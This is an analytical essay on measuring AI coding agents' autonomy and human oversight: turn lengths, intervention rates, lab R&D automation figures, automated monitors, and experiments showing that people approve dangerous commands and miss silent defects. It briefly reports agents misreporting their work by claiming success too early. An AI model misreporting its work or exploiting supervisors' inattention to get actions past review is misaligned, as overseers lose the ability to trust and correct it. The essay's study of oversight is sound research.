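Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls from the public API had a human in the loop in some way. The figure was 87% for tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws without help.

These percentages are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none, because a conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent, as when an agent moderates a user's message. The remaining 27%, or about 270,000 calls in the sample, is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

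Anthropic suggests two reasons why human involvement falls as tasks become more complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. The classifier's errors could also contribute. Both figures are upper bounds, but that doesn't establish whether the true gap is smaller or larger than 20 points. It would be smaller if Claude wrongly detects human involvement more often in short, simple tasks, and larger if it does so more often in long ones.

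Human involvement is a much looser measure than an interruption rate. As tasks became more complex, users interrupted Claude Code more, while human involvement on the API fell. Both can be true because a person who starts a long job and watches it closely may interrupt it twice while letting hundreds of tool calls run without intervening.

Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of API tool calls on a scale from 1, where the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, to 10, where it appears to be acting independently. It then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system is running averaged 8.0, automatic meeting reminders 7.6, and deploying bug fixes to live web applications 4.8. Sending reminders is surely easier than deploying bug fixes, so the ranking has little to do with capability. Companies may leave an agent alone because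 the job is too simple or harmless to need supervision, and the reminders had an average risk score of only 1.7 out of 10.

### How long the agent works before it stops

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds. The median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the rapid growth of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

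Anthropic focuses on these very long turns because they come from the most ambitious uses, and it says they point to where autonomy is heading. That is plausible, but such turns are rare. At four turns per session, one occurs about once in 250 sessions. A small group of unusual users could produce a trend in the 99.9th percentile while everyone else works as before. The stable median suggests that most people did keep working as before.

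A long turn may also contain little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses Claude Code logs from companies that use Jellyfish's software for tracking engineering work. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had been running for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, and another just checked something every ten minutes. Some turns may also be long because the agent is stuck and nobody has noticed yet. In Anthropic's table of reasons, 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, hanging or excessive.

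### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for a gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The longest turns grew smoothly and did not jump when new models came out.
2. If turn length depended only on the model's capability, it would have jumped with each release.
3. Other factors must therefore have contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product, and existing models were capable of more autonomy than people had been using.
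4. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent worked with less help and got better results.
5. Models can therefore handle more autonomy than they exercise.

The smooth growth is weaker evidence of unused capability in older models than it seems, because gradual adoption of a better model could also produce it. Suppose a new model can usefully work for 45 minutes where the old one managed 25. Some users will stay on the old model for a while, and others will try the new one on familiar tasks first and increase the difficulty as it succeeds. The curve would rise gradually, although the whole rise came from one sudden gain in capability. There would be an overhang only until users learned what the new model could do, and the smooth curve would not show that the old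 model had any unused capability.

(Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average, which also smooths jumps. But it would spread a jump over only a week, so it can't explain a rise that lasted three months.)

The growth may not have been smooth, either. Latent Space reads the chart as showing a dip in January and then a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. That model came out in the same month as the study, so there is little data after it. Jellyfish Research plotted later turns separately for each model. The 99.9th percentile held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes for Opus 4.6, but for its successor, Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption before settling near 90. Pooling the models may therefore hide a jump that shows up when they are plotted separately. Still, few people use a model in its first days, and among 1,000 turns the 99.9th percentile is practically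 the longest turn, so a handful of turns could have produced the spike.

Turn length also changes for reasons unrelated to trust. Anthropic acknowledges that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and that subagents can do parts of a job simultaneously. Both shorten turns without making the agent less autonomous. If a better model shortened some turns but also led users to attempt longer jobs, the two effects could partly cancel out, so that an important release barely changed the measured turn length.

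Product improvements are also a problem for the argument. If a new version of Claude Code let the same model keep track of longer jobs, turns would lengthen without a new model. But users of the old version would not have been holding the agent back, because the system they had could not do those jobs.

### From 5.4 interventions to 3.3

The figures from Anthropic's own staff are more relevant because they combine a measure of human involvement with a measure of success, but they are hard to interpret. The post doesn't define an intervention, and 5.4 per session is too many to be interruptions alone unless the sessions were very long. Even at the experienced users' rate of 9% of turns, 5.4 interruptions would take 60 turns, and a typical session in the June follow-up has about four. The count probably includes some kind of follow-up message. If so, it isn't comparable with the 5% and 9% per-turn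 rates, and the 39% drop may partly reflect shorter conversations.

Anthropic also says the success rate doubled but doesn't give the starting or final rate. The rate could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. At 20%, the agent would still fail four in five hard tasks, which would make it a poor candidate for more autonomy.

Even if both figures are accurate, better models could explain them. Anthropic released new models during this period, and a more capable model would succeed more often and need less help. That would show that capability and the autonomy exercised both increased, but not that there was a gap between them. Suppose in August the model could do 10 steps of a job unaided and employees let it do 6, and in December it could do 20 and they let it do all 20. Interventions would fall and success would rise, as Anthropic reports, even though the overhang shrank from 4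 steps to zero.

Another difficulty is that Claude decided which sessions belonged in the hardest of four categories and whether each task had succeeded. The success rate also depends heavily on the standard used. In the June follow-up, Anthropic found that 77% of sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice were at least partly successful in the classifier's judgment, but only 15% were successes with hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit (a saved change to the code). For users with at least intermediate expertise, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%.

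The success rate may also depend on the number of interventions. In the June study, a classifier used objections from the user as one sign of failure. If Claude used similar signs to judge the employees' sessions, sessions with fewer objections would look more successful for that reason alone. The higher success rate would then partly reflect the drop in interventions, so it would not confirm that the drop was harmless.

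Researchers could test for an overhang more directly with an experiment that keeps the model fixed, randomly assigns comparable tasks to sessions with and without step-by-step approval, and has people or automated tests check the results. If the agent succeeded as often without step-by-step approval, that would show the model was capable of more autonomy than the approval setting allowed.

### Turn length and METR's time horizons

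Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a human would need, while Anthropic's is the time Claude spent working, so the gap doesn't show that people were using only about a seventh of what the model could do.

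However, the five-hour figure measures how long the task would take a person, while the 42-minute figure measures how long the agent ran. If an agent can do a five-hour human job in 20 minutes, a 20-minute turn uses the model's full time horizon, and a faster version of the same model would use it in less time. METR also tests agents without users, whereas in Claude Code questions and interruptions cut turns short. Finally, METR's figure is tied to a success rate, but a 42-minute turn may have ended in failure.

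Anthropic makes these points about time and setting itself, and warns that the metrics are not directly comparable. It still says that together they suggest the latitude people grant models lags behind what the models can handle. The warning deserves more weight, because until someone converts the turns into human working time, the gap between five hours and 42 minutes could reflect either unused capability or just the speed at which the model works.

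Baumann and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that their 99.9th percentile turn, at 55 minutes, is well below METR's later estimate of 12 hours, though they specify that the 12 hours are human-equivalent. Jellyfish Research goes further and uses METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. METR's trend does not imply this, since a model's time horizon can double while its running time falls.

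Converting transcripts into human working time is possible in principle. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a language model to read an agent's transcript and estimate how long a person would have needed to do the work without AI. METR checked the method against 34 human estimates, and the model's figures were on average within a factor of two to three, with occasional larger misses. If an estimate of five hours is off by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 hour 40 minutes to 15 hours. The method can therefore distinguish a job of minutes from a job of days, but it is too imprecise to detect a modest overhang.

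### The same model with different users

The June follow-up probably provides better evidence that models can do more than people usually get from them. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, and counted how many actions the agent took after each prompt. The agent averaged about 5 actions per prompt in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. Part of this difference comes from the kinds of work experts bring and the models they use. With those and several other factors held constant, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, this compounds to about 41% more, which is much less than the raw difference but still substantial.

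The comparison accounts for model family, so a better model is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Expert sessions also succeeded more often, so the extra actions were probably not just wasted effort. How much autonomy the agent exercised evidently depended on the person directing it, as the February study argued.

Novices would not necessarily have got the same results by leaving the agent alone for longer. The classifier recognised experts partly by how precise their instructions were and by what they asked the agent to verify. A precise instruction gives the agent information it would otherwise have to request or guess. When a novice's agent stops after five actions, it may have done all that anyone could with the instructions it had.

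## Intervention figures from inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories have begun to publish figures on how their own researchers, who are among the most practised users of agents, work with them, to show how much of AI research AI now carries out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing data are mainly capability benchmarks, which may not reflect automation in real research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can reveal how much AI speeds up its own development. Such evidence is scarce, and *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

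In September 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how often people had stepped in during its research, and Anthropic published a rating of how much direction people had given in its own research.

### Successful tasks with at least one intervention

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, reports that in the previous six months, over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need a good deal of human steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks.

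The tasks came from OpenAI's research organisation, where "researcher" includes managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would take, as a proxy for difficulty, and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. The post's text doesn't define an intervention, so readers can't tell whether the term covers answering the agent's question, refusing an approval or sending a follow-up message. It also doesn't give an exact percentage for "over half".

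Humans can intervene in over half of tasks without supervising heavily. If turns were independent and humans intervened in only 7% of them, 52% of ten-turn tasks would include at least one intervention.

The figure also doesn't show that the successes depended on the interventions. Like some Claude Code users, a researcher may stop an agent because she changed her mind about the experiment or would rather do the last step herself.

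### What the failures would add

OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that succeeded. Suppose two laboratories each give their agents 100 tasks of 4–8 hours, with these invented results.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without an intervention | 36 | 12 |
| Succeeded with at least one | 54 | 18 |
| Failed without an intervention | 5 | 10 |
| Failed despite at least one | 5 | 60 |
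| Share of successes with an intervention | 60% | 60% |

Both laboratories could truthfully report that 60% of their successful tasks involved an intervention, but A's agents completed 36% of all tasks alone and B's only 12%. People intervened in 78 of B's tasks, and 60 of those still failed. Readers need the overall success rate and the number of tasks that failed despite intervention to tell the two laboratories apart. OpenAI's charts plot success and intervention rates by task length, but news outlets repeated the figure without them.

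A better agent can also raise the share of successful tasks that involved an intervention. Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 40 of 100 tasks, half of them with help. A new model completes the same 40 in the same way, plus another 20 that the old model failed even with help, but it needs one correction on each of those 20. Interventions now occur in 40 of 60 successes, so the share rises from 50% to 67%. A reader who expects interventions to fall as agents improve would wrongly conclude that the new model is worse, although it does at least as well on every task.

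Excluding uncertain outcomes could also distort the figure. A researcher who intervenes often leaves evidence of how the work is going, such as a complaint followed by thanks, while a task that nobody comments on may give the classifier less evidence. If 40 of 100 successful tasks had an intervention, and the classifier could confirm all 40 of those but only 30 of the other 60, the published share would be 57% instead of 40%. The published share could also be too low, for example if people intervene mostly on open-ended research whose outcome is hard to judge. The numbers of excluded tasks with and without an intervention would indicate how large the problem is.

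### Human hours read as running time

The four to eight hours given for these tasks is an estimate of how long they would take a person, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) correctly reports. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistakenly wrote that the tasks "took agents between four and eight hours".

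If an agent takes 30 minutes and one intervention to finish a job that would take a person six hours, Kahn's reading makes the agent look twelve times as independent as it was.

The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI's post also counts hours of agents' running time. It reports that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Kahn turned this figure into "more than three days of research output" per human day, but running time isn't output, because an agent can run for hours while it is stuck or waiting.

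Laboratories have blurred the distinction between how long an agent works and how long its tasks would take a person. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that METR found the company's Claude Mythos Preview model "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", but the 16 hours refer to how long the tasks would take a person.

### Estimating what agents finish unaided

OpenAI's data soon became part of a debate about whether AI that improves AI will cause runaway progress. Ramez Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), published on the blog Noahpinion, argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. A later Noahpinion post, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), lists his arguments, the first of which is that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process, according to OpenAI's data.

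How long a chunk can agents manage alone? OpenAI's figure permits a rough equivalent, for unaided work, of METR's time horizon with its 50% success rate. Let S be the success rate on tasks of a given length, and q the share of successes with at least one intervention. Then

share of tasks completed without an intervention = S × (1 − q)

For tasks of 4–8 hours, q is above 50%, so the result is below 50% even if every task succeeded. By this calculation, agents at OpenAI had an unaided horizon shorter than 4–8 hours.

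This is a fair account of how much autonomy the agents exercised, provided that "intervention" has roughly its ordinary meaning. It is a much weaker estimate of their capability, because it assumes that the agents would have failed every task they completed with help. Suppose S is 80% and q is 55%. The agents then completed 36% of tasks without an intervention and another 44% with one. If they would have completed a third of that second group anyway, the unaided rate is about 51%, and the horizon lies within the 4–8 hour range after all. If they would have completed all of it, the rate is 80%. There is no way to tell from OpenAI's figure which assumption is closest.

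OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, so an average over the six-month window probably understates what the latest agents could do. For example, if the unaided rate had climbed steadily from 20% to 52%, with equal numbers of tasks throughout, it would average 36%.

The choice of tasks biases the figures in the opposite direction. Researchers presumably hand over jobs that suit the agent. OpenAI says that high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of agents' output. An agent would probably succeed less often across all of the laboratory's six-hour jobs than on the ones it receives. As trust grows, researchers may also hand over harder jobs of the same estimated length, so the unaided rate could stay flat while the agents improved.

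The data show that agents completed fewer than half of these tasks without help, but not that they couldn't have completed more. OpenAI could test that by choosing a random sample of tasks and having researchers agree not to step in until the agent stops. The result alone wouldn't settle whether Naam's conclusion is right, because he also bases it on diminishing returns to research and the rising cost of computing power.

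### Rating the work instead of counting interventions

Anthropic had previously relied on narrower evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines the company's February 2026 risk report, notes that models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. The company therefore based its judgement mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

In September, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains, it uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 to AL5, and these levels matter most here:

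- AL0: AI plays no part.
- AL3: AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI leads, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
- AL5: AI works with full autonomy and no human in the loop.

Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), Ghaffary writes that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%. The 90% includes the 26%, which leaves about two-thirds of the work at AL3, although the wording could suggest two separate quantities.

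The index has one clear advantage over an intervention rate: it covers work people never give to an agent. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks and gives its agents only the ten easiest, which they complete without intervention. The intervention rate is zero, so the agents look fully autonomous. On Epoch AI's scale, at most 10% of the laboratory's work would be at AL4 and the other 90% at AL0.

It also takes account of the direction people give at the start. If a researcher writes four pages of exact instructions and the agent follows them without interruption, the task has no interventions but is still under close human direction, so it is probably AL3. If another researcher asks for the same result in one sentence and corrects the agent twice, the agent might still have done most of the work from a high-level prompt, which is AL4. The second task would then have the higher rating despite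 having more interventions.

These ratings require more judgement than counting does. "Large portions" of a task and "most" of it are similar in meaning, as are close direction and supervision. If much of the work lies near that boundary, a small change in how raters apply the definitions could move a large share of it from AL3 to AL4. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate the work. If employees mentioned Claude more often in Slack, those models would have more evidence of its involvement even if it was doing no more work. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for such effects to explain alone, but independent human ratings of a sample of tasks from both February and August would make it easier to trust.

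The OpenAI and Anthropic figures do not show which company is ahead, because they cover different kinds of work. Among successful 4–8 hour tasks that people at OpenAI chose to give to agents, somewhat less than half had no intervention. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of all measured research and development work.

### Actions that a machine blocks

Anthropic published monitoring figures alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs. According to Mint, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. That comes to at least 21,000 blocks.

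The monitor blocks these actions without a person deciding to stop them, so one in 47,000 is not a human intervention rate. People designed the monitor and chose what it should catch, just as the developers of Claude Code designed auto mode, but they don't judge each action themselves and may never learn that an agent attempted it. As a human intervention rate, one in 47,000 would be extraordinarily low. If those 30,000 agents made all the decisions, an agent running day and night would go about six weeks between blocks.

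The count also omits most of the reasons a researcher would step in. The monitoring system is designed to detect threats, including behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, so an agent could go six weeks without a block even if its user corrected it every hour for other reasons. If a researcher halts an agent that has spent a day running a harmless but useless experiment, for example, that intervention isn't included in the one in 47,000.

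A second system, which examines transcripts after the agents have acted, does involve people. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans. This figure is not an intervention rate either, because a review leads to an intervention only if the reviewer then stops or changes work that is still under way. If 50 is roughly as many cases as the staff can read in a week, the number would also stay the same when the agents behaved worse.

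### Two studies of Anthropic's own staff

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analysed 200,000 transcripts of employees' Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. On average, human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of consecutive tool calls rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Estimated task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Anthropic concluded that engineers were delegating more complex work and that Claude required less oversight.

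A human turn is a contribution by the person, such as a correction, an answer to a question or a new request. If the count includes the opening request, follow-ups fell from 5.2 to 3.1 per transcript, or by about 40%. These figures don't count interventions. Anthropic's February 2026 study reported 5.4 interventions per employee session for August 2025, which is more than the 4.1 human turns per transcript for the same month. The two studies must therefore have differed in what they counted, what they treated as one session, or which sessions they sampled.

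According to Anthropic's summary, Claude Code "generally handles around 20" actions before it needs human input. The researchers measured the longest run of tool calls in each transcript, then averaged those across transcripts. A transcript with runs of 3, 4 and 21 calls has a longest run of 21 but an average run of about 9. The doubling is still informative, but a typical run was probably much shorter than 20 calls.

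The conclusion about oversight is less certain, because fewer human turns could mean less steering during the work, with as much checking afterwards as before. In the same month, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude. Respondents described checking its output, particularly when the stakes were high. An engineer who reviews a finished change and finds nothing wrong adds no human turn to the transcript.

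The second study, from October 2026, found that Claude spent around 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (2026). This figure excludes agents that run without an employee directing them. The study used internal data and 17 interviews, and two of its four authors are economists at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026).

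How long an agent waits depends on how quickly people reply, so a figure of 80 per cent does not necessarily mean that it can barely manage alone. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a job at four in the afternoon. It makes 20 tool calls in 30 minutes and asks her a question. After she answers, it makes 30 more calls in 30 minutes, until she stops it and immediately types a correction. It then makes a final 10 calls in 15 minutes and succeeds. The table compares two versions of this invented session, which differ only in when she answers the question.

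| Measure | She answers in one minute | She answers at nine the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Successful task with an intervention? | Yes | Yes |
| Human turns, including the request | 3 | 3 |
| Longest run of tool calls | 30 | 30 |
| Share of session time spent waiting | 1% | 93% |

The agent did the same work and needed the same help both times, but the waiting share rose because she went home. It would also rise if the agent became faster. An agent that works for 10 minutes and waits for 40 is idle 80% of the time. If a new model does the same work in 5 minutes and the person takes as long to reply as before, the agent is idle 89% of the time.

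Some human effort has also moved to work that a count of interventions would miss. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that meta-work (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An engineer who spends an hour writing better standing instructions for her agents may interrupt them less for weeks, partly because of the help she gave them beforehand.

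By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour their operators worked. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, explains that these hours count time spent computing and using tools, not useful work. If they exclude waiting, and the 80% waiting share applies to the same sessions, each hour of human work corresponded to 30 hours of open sessions (6 ÷ 0.2). Subagents working in parallel would lower that number. Even so, many sessions must have been left open overnight or while their users attended to other sessions. One engineer quoted by NDTV described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". According to the Russian report, Anthropic estimates that reading everything these sessions produced could take some teams more than half of their working week.

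## Few interventions: a reliable agent or an inattentive supervisor

When engineers run more agents than they can keep up with, a low intervention rate may reflect how little they see rather than how well the agents work. People usually take a drop in interventions to mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes and can work more autonomously. This inference assumes that people intervene when the agent makes a mistake.

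The second premise depends on which interventions the developer counted. The first premise is weaker, because Claude Code users often interrupt for reasons other than a mistake, such as wanting to do the next step themselves. A mistake also leads to an intervention only if somebody notices it and decides to act.

### Two agents with the same rate

A simple model, invented for illustration, separates these steps:

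interventions = problems × chance of noticing × chance of acting + interventions not caused by a problem

Here are two cases that give the same total.

| Per 100 turns | Reliable agent, careful supervisor | Unreliable agent, inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of noticing a problem | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of acting on a noticed problem | 90% | 80% |
| Problems corrected | 7.2 | 7.2 |
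| Other interventions | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total interventions | 9 | 9 |
| Problems left uncorrected | 2.8 | 22.8 |

The published rate would be 9 per 100 turns in both cases, but the second agent leaves about eight times as many problems behind. The total can't distinguish the two cases because it is one number that depends on four unknowns. Even a reader who knew that 1.8 interventions had other causes could conclude only that there were at least 7.2 problems.

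Trends in the rate are just as ambiguous. Suppose the rate in the first case falls from 9 to 5 and the other interventions stay at 1.8. If the agent improved, problems fell from 10 to about 4.4, and only 1.2 now go uncorrected. If instead the agent stayed the same and the supervisor's chance of noticing a problem fell from 80% to 36%, there are still 10 problems, and 6.8 go uncorrected.

The model is crude because it treats all problems as equally easy to notice and assumes that every intervention fixes the problem. But it shows what a reader would need to know. Several experiments have measured parts of it by planting errors for people to find.

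### How often people notice

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked separately whether people checked a coding agent's work, noticed defects and fixed them. The 36 participants, who all knew some Python, each did six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automated checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

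In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The study has usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects. In 65 of them, the participant went beyond the compulsory checks. In 40, the participant checked something specific to the task's requirements, and in 35 this produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised what the evidence meant in 30 attempts and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more by other routes, for a total of 28.

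In the model's terms, people noticed about 45% of the silent defects (32 of 71) and successfully acted on 88% of those (28 of 32). Most of the defects that went unfixed were never noticed. In 79% of the cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Paying attention also involved few actions that intervention counts record. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading or thinking. An ordinary log shows little difference between a person reading code closely and one who has left the desk.

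People may also notice a smaller share of problems as the agent improves. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, the number of problems and the share noticed are linked in the model. Suppose an improved agent causes 5 problems instead of 10, and the supervisor relaxes and notices 40% of them instead of 80%. If she still corrects 90% of the problems she notices, she makes 1.8 corrections instead of 7.2. Corrections fall by three-quarters although problems only halve, and slightly more problems go uncorrected (3.2 instead of 2.8).

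These were laboratory tasks, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low. People may notice more defects in code they know and care about. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which probably kept participants more alert than a mostly reliable agent would.

Real agents can make their own mistakes harder to notice. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, 23% of breakdowns involved an agent misreporting its work, for example by claiming success too early. The rate of breakdowns fell over time, but the share that involved misreporting grew. The researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer objected, so the rate could have fallen because agents improved or because developers noticed fewer problems.

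### Approving almost everything

Approval prompts show supervision more directly, because they force a person to decide. Users of Claude Code rarely refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% by August.

Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone is not good evidence for either view. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 is for a dangerous command, and users refuse another 2 in 100 for unrelated reasons. The approval rate will be 97% if users catch every dangerous command and 98% if they catch none.

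The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret because the two percentages cover prompts from different users and for different commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative to manual approval on 24 March, and by June almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without a prompt.

As further evidence of inattention, Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains many decisions, any one of which could be a reason to reject it. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each decision independently, they would reject about 39% of plans that contained 16 decisions, even if they gave each decision no more thought than a permission request.

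Interviews and surveys provide better evidence of habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when rushed. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust.

Even a careful user may be unable to tell from a prompt whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports fall into both groups). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. She has almost no chance of noticing a problem, however long she looks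 at the prompt.

### The planted command

Anthropic tested users' vigilance in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers coded in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

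Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands in large numbers, but the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary work. The testers were not working in their own codebases or on real projects, so they had little to lose. Some may have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway, so the 13.6% combines the chance of noticing the danger with the chance of acting on it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

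The fall from 17% to 5% is a comparison between different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. If the vendor didn't choose at random when the command appeared, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue is still the more natural explanation, but an experiment would need to assign the timing at random to establish it.

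Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, where it reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) readily accepts that constant requests for confirmation make people careless. But he asks for more independent verification of the company's security claims, mainly those about hidden instructions in material the agent reads. The announcement describes the participants as "paid developers" in a chart, which Willison reproduces, but as professional testers in its text. The difference matters because someone who doesn't write code for a living may not recognise a dangerous command.

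Supervision was much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these 7 and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

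Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions called for refusal. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many ordinary ones.

The three experiments show how much the catch rate affects an estimate of problems based on interventions. The last column of the table divides the model's 7.2 corrected problems by each catch rate.

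| Experiment | What people had to catch | Share caught | Problems implied by 7.2 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Actions beyond the request | 59.6% | 12 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in code | 39.4% | 18 |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | 13.6% | 53 |

None of these catch rates applies directly to another product or type of mistake. But a reader who doesn't know which rate is closest to the truth can't tell whether the agent caused 12 problems or 53.

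### Disagreement about what needs an intervention

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) gives reason to doubt the model's assumption so far that the number of problems is a fact a good enough observer could establish. Three trained annotators read the record of a Claude agent that struggled with but eventually fixed a bug in astropy, an astronomy library. Each annotator worked independently, following the same written instructions, and marked which of the agent's 56 actions called for someone to make it pause, reconsider or explain what was unclear.

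They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was marked by all three, and only six were marked by two of them. Their agreement on where to intervene was 0.047 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Agreement varied between pairs of annotators. The first and second shared three marked actions, compared with about one expected by chance. The second and third shared none, though chance alone would have produced between one and two. Modgil had discarded the third annotator's first pass, which flagged 53 actions, and collected new labels after clearer instructions, so that pass doesn't explain the differences.

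If these annotators had supervised the agent and acted on every mark, one would have intervened 2.5 times as often as another over the same work. Hiring stricter supervisors would raise a company's intervention rate even if the agent stayed the same.

One run and three annotators can't show how much supervisors disagree in general. Supervisors would probably agree more about a command that deletes a database than about whether an agent should reconsider its approach. The result applies best to the second type of judgement, which corrections during ordinary coding often require.

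### Reviewers who approve more over time

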